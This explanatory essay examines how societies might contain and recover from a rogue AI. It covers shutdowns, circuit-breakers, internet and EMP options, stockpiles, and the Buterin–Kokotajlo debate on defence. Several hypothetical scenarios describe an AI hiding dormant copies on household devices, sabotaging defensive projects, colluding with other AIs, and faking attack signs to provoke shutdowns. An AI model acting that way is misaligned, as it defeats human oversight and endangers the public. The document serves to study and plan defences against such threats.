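A simple model shows how much this matters. All its figures are illustrative. Suppose a country has 100 pumping stations, of which only 20 still work. Each week crews repair a share r of the broken stations, and the AI breaks a share a of the working ones. The share that works, F, stops changing when repairs and losses are equal:

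r × (1 − F) = a × F, so F = r / (r + a)

| Repaired each week (r) | Broken each week (a) | Working after 10 weeks | After 20 weeks | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 72 | 90 | 100 |
| 10% | 10% | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 30% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 5% | 10% | 31 | 33 | 33 |

In the last row, the AI also targets the repair crews, which halves the rate of repair. It might send them to the wrong places or cut off their fuel.

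Early progress would be a poor guide to the outcome. The number of working stations rises from 20 to 28 in the first week if nobody interferes, and to 26 if the AI breaks 10 per cent of them. The difference becomes obvious only after several weeks, when recovery against the AI levels off. Even then, a shortage of spare parts could also explain the levelling off.

Faster repairs can't fully make up for continuing attacks. If the AI breaks 10 per cent of the working stations each week, crews must repair 90 per cent of the broken ones each week to keep 90 out of 100 stations running. Crews who repair only 10 per cent a week could keep the same number running if defenders cut the share the AI breaks each week to about 1 per cent. Stopping the attacks is therefore usually more urgent than hiring more crews.

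Damage can also slow the repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a communications failure that hinders emergency coordination, which delays the repair of the communications. Suppose crews working at full speed could repair 20 per cent of the broken stations a week, but their speed falls in proportion to the share of stations still running. If the AI breaks 10 per cent of the working stations a week, half of all stations still work in the long run. If it breaks 20 per cent, the number eventually falls to zero. With a steady repair rate of 10 per cent, it would have settled at a third.

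The model leaves out choices by both sides. An AI would probably break the most useful stations rather than random ones, or wait until the crews had moved on. Crews could also adapt, for instance by replacing the remote control with a hand wheel at each station they repaired. The number of stations the AI could break each week would then fall, and recovery might be complete after all.

### Accidents and adversaries

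Gruetzemacher's framework for managing a loss of control uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers cases where regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". A response plan is useful only in the extremely costly cases. For the impossible ones, he wants societies to prepare in advance so that recovery would be possible, though still extremely costly. For example, robots could have a hardware check that stops them from working unless they regularly receive a coded permission from equipment under human control. Power stations could keep emergency shutdown controls that no hacker could bypass, and restarting a station could require two people to be physically present.

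A partial takeover would be extremely damaging but recoverable as long as people controlled something the AI couldn't do without. Leaders in a crisis might not know whether they still did. Measures that would do little harm would be worth trying anyway, but shutting down a country's power could kill many people without stopping the AI if it had its own supply.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, many AI systems might use up electricity or money that other services need, reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. Nothing works against the repairs, so the trouble ends once people disconnect the systems from one another. In an adversarial case, an AI resists and adapts.

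He recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, meaning automatic cut-offs that people install beforehand and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. They should fail safe, so that a broken circuit-breaker disconnects the system. For an adversary, he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures. People in authority decide on each step and keep it in force until they have verified the threat is gone.

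| Class of incident | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalating measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restrictions on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated software, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against it |
| 1: serious restrictions | Emergency shutdown orders, division of national networks, control of computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, joint international action |
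| 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production |

Gruetzemacher suggests moving up to the next class of measures when an incident threatens about as much damage as those measures would cause. He thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be catastrophic. But he thinks an automatic cut-off with an extreme threshold could be useful in incidents where people may have lost the ability to order the cut-off themselves.

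Circuit-breakers also seem poorly suited to one of his examples of accidental loss of control, in which people depend on AI for so long that they forget how to manage without it. Disconnecting the AI takes a moment, but staff who have never run a waterworks by hand would need months of training.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how to tell which kind of incident is happening. If people mistake an adversary for an accident and reset the circuit-breaker, they give it another chance. The opposite mistake may leave hospitals without networks for weeks while people search for an adversary that doesn't exist. It may be safer to assume an adversary until investigators have found the cause, provided that people can endure the shutdown.

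### Containment and dormant copies

Gruetzemacher divides the response before recovery into containment, which stops the AI from doing more harm, and threat neutralization, which removes the danger. Containment targets the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power that an AI would need to operate worldwide. In the pumping station model, containment lowers *a*, but it may also switch off working stations.

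Containment is easiest shortly after an AI has escaped. Gruetzemacher describes a brief window in which a highly capable AI operates independently but still relies on identifiable computers and has not set up spare ones elsewhere. An AI that controlled only one company's machines might still be in this window. Later, cutting off data centres could achieve much less, because the AI might have spread to ordinary people's devices, which authorities can't easily reach.

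A contained AI may still exist. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of itself on many household devices, along with a small program that follows the news. Once the program finds reports that people are lifting the restrictions, it starts the AI again. The AI would run slowly on scattered hardware, but it would have learned from its first failure. Even without such preparations, an AI might restart because people switched its old computers back on.

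Restoring services early is dangerous because the remaining copies of the AI would regain everything that containment had taken from them. Suppose an AI has copies on 100,000 machines and a clean-up removes 99.9 per cent of them, leaving 100. If that number doubled every day, it would reach 100,000 again in about ten days. The copies would spread more slowly if engineers had fixed the weaknesses that let the AI in. Rebuilding alone may not be enough. In July 2026, agents regained control of OpenAI's rebuilt software server with a key that earlier agents had left behind.

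Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a safe mode so that engineers can check them before they return to normal use. He also notes that recovery can begin before the AI has been removed, as long as containment stays in place. People might restore the electricity, for example, but leave networks and household devices offline. Water pumps and refrigerators would then work again, while banks and delivery companies would have to use paper, and telephones if those didn't depend on the same networks.

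### Drastic global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. The options it covers are an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools built to fight the rogue AI.

People could try to disable an AI's hardware by exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer doubts that this option is viable and estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. The damage would be very uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse and large data centres may be among the better shielded. The power grid would probably suffer more. Other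 nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and fire back. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the pulse might hurt people's ability to fight more than the AI's.

Shutting down the internet would remove the AI's main way to spread and coordinate its copies, but the internet has few central points of failure. One method is to disable the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine are based in the United States. But saved records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly. Another method is to stop the largest network operators from directing traffic, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States.

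Engineers could also disconnect the cables themselves. There are more than 1,000 exchanges where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, so disconnecting all of them in time would be impossible. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though the rest could take other routes. Gruetzemacher thinks partial disruption could still be useful. Any of these methods would also interrupt payments, public safety services and industrial controls. They would contain the AI without destroying it, and people would have to organise the search for the remaining copies without the internet.

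The AI tools would do less damage to infrastructure, but they don't exist yet. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and a hunter/killer AI that would find and delete it. The hunter would have an advantage because people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on stolen machines. But strict limits on the hunter's behaviour might make it lose to an opponent with none, and without those limits the hunter might itself escape control. Gruetzemacher thinks these tools are more useful for removing an AI after containment, because they can't quickly cut off its power or networks.

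Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to work reliably. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and, above all, preventing one. His pessimism applies most strongly to an AI with copies scattered around the world. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or dividing a network, which could be enough against an AI that controls only one company or one region's waterworks.

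### Stocks that make a shutdown bearable

Leaders may hesitate to order even a local shutdown because of the harm it would do. Suppose a shutdown would kill 100,000 people but would certainly stop an out-of-control AI that would otherwise kill a million. Ordering it would save lives on average only if there were more than a 10 per cent chance that the AI was out of control. If stocks of food, medicine and fuel reduced the deaths from the shutdown to 10,000, that threshold would fall to 1 per cent. Leaders could then act on much weaker evidence, probably earlier, and the threat of a shutdown would be more likely to deter an AI.

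Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. Jehn and colleagues modelled how global shocks, including a worldwide loss of infrastructure to cyberattacks, would affect food supplies, and Gruetzemacher takes their work as evidence of how fragile the supply chains are. He also cites a 2015 paper by Denkenberger and Pearce on feeding everyone if a disaster killed the crops or blocked out the sun. He says no state has acted on this research.

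A shutdown would be easier to handle than a blocked sun in one respect, because crops would keep growing and existing grain would still be edible. The milling, transport and payment that bring food to people would fail, and later so would the supply of fuel to farms. A country of 10 million people would need about 600,000 tonnes of grain to feed everyone for 90 days. At an assumed price of $300 a tonne, that is $180 million, or $18 a person, before the cost of storing and replacing it. The grain and the means to grind and cook it would have to be near the people who needed them, because lorries might not be running.

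Other needs are harder to cover. Many medicines spoil or need refrigeration, and people on ventilators or dialysis can't go without electricity for long. Gruetzemacher adds that losing the gas supply could be especially dangerous in cold countries in winter. An article in Small Wars Journal recommends keeping local stores of medicine, fuel, food and water, and preparing hospitals to treat large numbers of casualties while their computers are impaired. It also recommends that governments encourage households to keep some cash and install generators, solar panels and batteries. But if a million home batteries take software updates from one manufacturer, an AI that controls the manufacturer could switch them all off.

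The US military uses a planning rule that could help here. According to Small Wars Journal, it gives communications and other essential systems a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency method. A hospital pharmacy might order drugs over the internet, then by telephone if that failed, then by radio, and finally by sending a driver with a paper list. The backups would add little protection if all four methods relied on the same computer network.

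Stocks also give searchers more time to find hidden copies. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a copy remains after containment, each week of searching halves that chance, and the AI's return would do as much harm as 20 weeks of shutdown. The first week of searching lowers the expected harm by the equivalent of 5 weeks of shutdown, the second by 2.5 and the third by 1.25. A fourth would lower it by only about 0.6, less than the harm of another week's shutdown, so people should restore services after three weeks, with about a 6 per cent chance that a copy remains. If stocks made the shutdown, but not the AI's return, only a quarter as harmful, people should search for five weeks, which would lower the chance to about 1.6 per cent.

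An AI might try to exploit this readiness by faking signs of a much larger attack to get people to shut down their own infrastructure. Three shutdowns of a month each would empty a 90-day store. Making shutdowns easier would also lead to more false alarms. Governments could reduce both problems by keeping shutdowns as local as possible and refilling the stores between them.

### Evidence that the AI has gone

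Silence is weak evidence that an AI has gone, though it is the most obvious sign. Suppose people initially put the chance that a copy remains at 50 per cent. If a surviving copy had a 30 per cent chance of revealing itself each month, six quiet months would reduce that probability to about 11 per cent. If the monthly chance were only 3 per cent, the probability would still be 45 per cent. A copy waiting for people to lift the restrictions might do nothing until then, in which case the quiet months would provide no evidence that it had gone.

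Searching computers directly would be better. The AI's developer would normally have a copy of the model, so investigators could look for matching data on other machines. They could miss a copy that had changed or encrypted itself, and they would have to reach every device that might hold one. Electricity meters could reveal a large model running in secret, but a stored copy uses no power. Records of where the AI had been would help investigators decide which machines to search, provided the AI had not been able to alter those records.

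Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing computers and network equipment wherever the AI might have been would give nearly complete confidence that it was gone. He doubts that people would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. They would be strongly tempted to switch the old machines back on, especially if the AI had shown no activity for months. They could also bring the AI back by loading files that contained a copy onto the new machines, so engineers would have to check old data before using it.

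If the takeover were limited to one company, replacing its computers could be quite practical. The owners could scrap the machines in a few buildings, reinstall software from copies made before the takeover, and let other firms serve the customers in the meantime. If the takeover involved stolen computers around the world, nobody could draw up a complete list of machines to replace.

Where replacement is impossible, people could reconnect one region first and watch it closely while the others stayed offline. If the AI reappeared there, they could disconnect the region again and learn where the copy had been hiding. But the AI could also stay hidden until the rest of the country was back online.

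## Can defenders who use AI adapt as fast as the attacker?

An attacker that can study a fixed defence for long enough will probably find a way through it. Defenders with AI can run the same search on their own systems and repair what they find, so the defence doesn't have to stay fixed. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) treats attack and defence as linked processes in which both sides keep learning.

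In one of Li and Zhu's examples, an AI defender suspects that an intruder has broken into a machine. It can disconnect the machine, which limits the damage but may reveal that the intruder has been noticed, or it can watch for a while to learn what the intruder wants. Li and Zhu would let the AI handle routine cases and leave the most serious ones to people. But waiting for a person takes time, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got from their first command on a server to administrator access in less than 13 hours. An engineer who slept through the first eight would have had less than five left to respond. Defenders who want a faster response have to give their AI more freedom to act, which is wise only if they can trust it.

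### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a detailed forecast written as a story. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities. They infect almost everyone before a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill most of the survivors.

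Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario's leading AI gains godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly the same, even though medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He thinks people with technology that good would also have much better protection against disease, hacking and manipulation.

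For disease, Buterin estimates that filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could cut airborne transmission fourfold. Tests that let people learn within hours that they are infected could cut it threefold, and a general boost to the immune system 1.5-fold, for a combined factor of 18. He says a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop even measles, but the lower end of that range isn't enough. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction brings that to one or less, but a tenfold reduction leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease keeps spreading.

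Buterin expects defenders to win at computer security eventually, though he admits that many experts disagree. A superintelligent bug finder greatly helps an attacker if nobody else has one, but if everybody does, developers can use it to find the flaws in each program before release. He expects flaws to survive where security matters little or where people's intentions are hard to define, but not in the programs that keep people alive.

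To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. A Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for rumours and suspicious links is an early example. If time is short, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and key programmers to have this kind of help.

Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already has a comfortable position in the world, though he doesn't promise people a clean victory. His defences work only if local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack all of their defences at once, and it hasn't persuaded people that defence is unnecessary.

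### Who would build the defences?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) concedes that real events would be messier than the AI 2027 scenario and that careful preparation could foil any particular attack strategy, including biological weapons. His main objection is that nobody trustworthy would be left to prepare. He expects the leading company to have absorbed or beaten its rivals by 2028, so misaligned AIs would produce nearly all the advanced technology and would sabotage any defence that threatened their plans.

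He also thinks surviving the first strike would not be enough to win. France might protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers and still lose to an army of robots from American and Chinese factories.

Kokotajlo thinks even a friendly AI would probably lose if it were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the lead and at least one had an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intend. But he expects aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, replied that a six-month delay seems fine because robots and other physical infrastructure take years to roll out.

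How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is about 2.8 times as capable as a rival six months behind. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Buterin similarly said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between two AIs' capabilities, while faster growth widens it, and that one sudden breakthrough could put its discoverer too far ahead to catch.

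Buterin therefore wants AI capability to spread, so that no single AI gets far ahead. Kokotajlo agrees with him that hostility to open-source AI is becoming riskier.

### Measures that society might refuse

The more developers there are, however, the more likely one of them is to be careless. Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) argues that a trustworthy AI might fail to protect us from a careless developer's hostile one because it wouldn't be permitted to take the necessary actions, even if it were able to.

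The trustworthy AI would need full access to the military's computers to close every gap in them, and generals would hesitate to grant that access. The same applies to the power grid. The AI might have to break into data centres worldwide, including secret military ones, to find every dangerous project. It might need to answer a mass disinformation campaign with one of its own. Byrnes suspects that a company careful enough to build a trustworthy AI would also be too careful to let it do any of this. The company might go on using the AI for cancer research until a competitor's AI attacked.

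The company could instead give away its safe design, but every developer would have to accept it. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that all would accept is 54 per cent with twelve developers and about 8 per cent with fifty.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that a trustworthy AI with a head start could become far more powerful than any follower without violating another state's territory, partly by expanding into space. Byrnes doubted that a cautious company would order that either. Others pointed out that monitoring for new pathogens is already legal, and that the discovery of a weapon capable of killing everyone would quickly change what people accept. Ukraine's parliament changed its data law just before the Russian invasion, so legislators can act quickly when they see a threat coming, but they might have no warning of a treacherous turn.

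Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, examine how the law limits defending AIs. A hostile AI can steal money, take over servers and bribe people, while a defending AI has to obey the law because its owners are liable for what it does. A security company's AI can protect its clients' machines but may have few legal options outside them. A police AI can act only after a crime and on its own territory, and an army's AI that acts abroad might start a war. Defenders do have some advantages, such as public credibility, staff and the cooperation of the authorities.

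Barten and Martin recommend several layers of defence, so that one layer can catch what another misses. If three independent layers each miss 20 per cent of attacks, only 0.8 per cent get through. But an attacker who can try five different routes, each with three such layers, has about a 4 per cent chance of finding a way in, and one unguarded route makes all the other layers useless. They call a version of this the single domain theorem: the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in one domain and that is enough for a takeover. This is true almost by definition. It is harder to know whether any one domain, such as hacking or biology, is enough, and they leave the overall balance between attack and defence uncertain.

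They don't think solving alignment would rule out an AI takeover, because an AI's owner might want one. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if many people controlled powerful AIs, whoever attacked first would probably win by hiding and improving their AI before the others did.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence so far on how fast defenders with AI can adapt. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with unusual hacking skill, so they could search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

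Anthropic also searched for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. Repairs to these projects fell behind the discovery of flaws. Experts normally confirm a flaw before Anthropic reports it to the maintainers, who look after the project. Some maintainers asked for unchecked reports, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these by late May. The maintainers then have to write a fix, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

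Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the company's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated it.

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Anthropic | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Remainder | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and learned of about 23 fixes. The true backlog is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the company can miss fixes that nobody announces and because some of the reports were wrong. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by an employee of the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months into the project. The ledger showed 202 fixed flaws and 245 withdrawn reports, while the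 dashboard listed 421 fixes. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. In June, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) had complained that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic would not release the details.

Companies that repair their own code can move faster, because they don't have to go through outside volunteers. Anthropic says a publicly available model helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly for businesses working on their own software.

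A fix protects nobody until people install it. According to CyberScoop's account of Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, organisations took a median of 43 days to completely patch a flaw that criminals were already exploiting, up from 32 the year before. They completely fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws, down from 38 per cent. CPO Magazine points out that the data end in October 2025, so the AI models of 2026 can't have caused the slowdown. One cause was that organisations had more to patch, with the median number of these flaws per organisation rising from 11 to 16, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Verizon also says AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours.

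An organisation with 16 flaws to patch needs to be very reliable on each one to patch them all. If it has a 90 per cent chance of patching each flaw, independently of the others, it has only about a 19 per cent chance of patching all 16. If the chance for each flaw is 99 per cent, the chance of patching all 16 is about 85 per cent.

If a fix takes two weeks to write and 43 days to install, systems are exposed for roughly 57 days. If an AI wrote the fix in an hour, installing it would still take 43 days. Many organisations test an update before installing it, and power station operators can't restart their control computers at any time. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw. Anthropic attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Finding flaws faster can therefore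 make things worse for a while, even if Buterin is right about the long run.

### Designing a vaccine and delivering it

Software fixes have a big advantage over medicines because they can be copied at almost no cost. Scientists designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that could design a vaccine instantly would have shortened those eleven months by only a few days, because the speed of the response depended on trials, factories and deliveries. Byrnes used the same example to argue that some delays come from politics and blame-avoidance, which intelligence alone may not fix.

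Vaccine developers have set themselves a target of developing a vaccine within 100 days in future pandemics. In that time, a new disease that started with 100 cases and doubled every five days would infect about 100 million people if nothing slowed it down. The protection that matters most against a deliberate attack in many cities at once is therefore whatever people installed beforehand, such as filters, which can stop a new germ on the first day regardless of who designed the germ.

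But the filters only help where someone has installed them. If only half of all transmission happens in places with the improved air, Buterin's fourfold reduction shrinks to 1.6-fold, and his total reduction falls from 18-fold to about 7-fold. With a disease that each infected person would otherwise pass to 15 others, each would still infect about two.

Buterin thinks an economy that can cover fields with robot factories by 2030 could also fit buildings with lamps and sensors. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people prepare this way. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, he asked why nobody, before AI-induced psychosis appeared, had built an AI to talk people out of it. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* warns against assuming that cheaper and better defensive technology is enough to give defenders the advantage.

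### Defenders that share the attacker's faults

A misaligned AI that people trusted with their defence could sabotage it without refusing the work. Kokotajlo imagines one that supports all sorts of impressive defensive projects except those that would stop it. Davidson suggests asking human experts for their own list of the 50 best ideas, and treating a good idea that the AI missed as a sign of sabotage.

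One such sign would not prove much. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that their AI is sabotaging the work, and that a saboteur is twice as likely as an honest AI to miss a good idea. One omission raises that chance to 18 per cent, and five independent omissions raise it to 78 per cent. An AI that knew about the test could include every idea on the experts' list but carry out the important ones badly.

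Defenders could use several AIs to check one another, but Abram Demski, another participant, noted that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the AIs might all be misaligned. Lukas Finnveden thinks they would then probably cooperate to overthrow people and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might inform on the others for a reward, and that people could back their offer with courts and contracts. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough, and adds that if the AIs were far more capable than us, we probably couldn't tell which accusations were true. Informers would be most useful earlier, when people could still check the evidence.

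An attacker can also take over an honest defender. An AI with permission to change software and isolate machines throughout a country would be a valuable target, and Buterin warns that a powerful AI could turn central defences into weapons. This is one reason he would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than hunt attackers. Kokotajlo thinks hunting attackers is sometimes the only option. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour.

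Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 5 per cent chance of a crippling attack every year, so that 50 suffer one on average. A shared AI defender lowers that chance to 1 per cent, but each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the defender itself is compromised, which would cripple all of them. The average falls to about 15 a year, but the defender has added a common-cause failure that could take down every hospital's computers at once.

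If five unrelated AIs each defended 200 hospitals, the average loss would still be about 15 hospitals, but the chance of losing all 1,000 through compromised defenders would be negligible. If all five were versions of one model, that chance could again be as high as 1 in 200.

This kind of failure doesn't require an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Sending an update to a few machines first would catch most such faults. But if the trial lasts a day, the remaining machines stay exposed for that day, and an attacker may need only hours.
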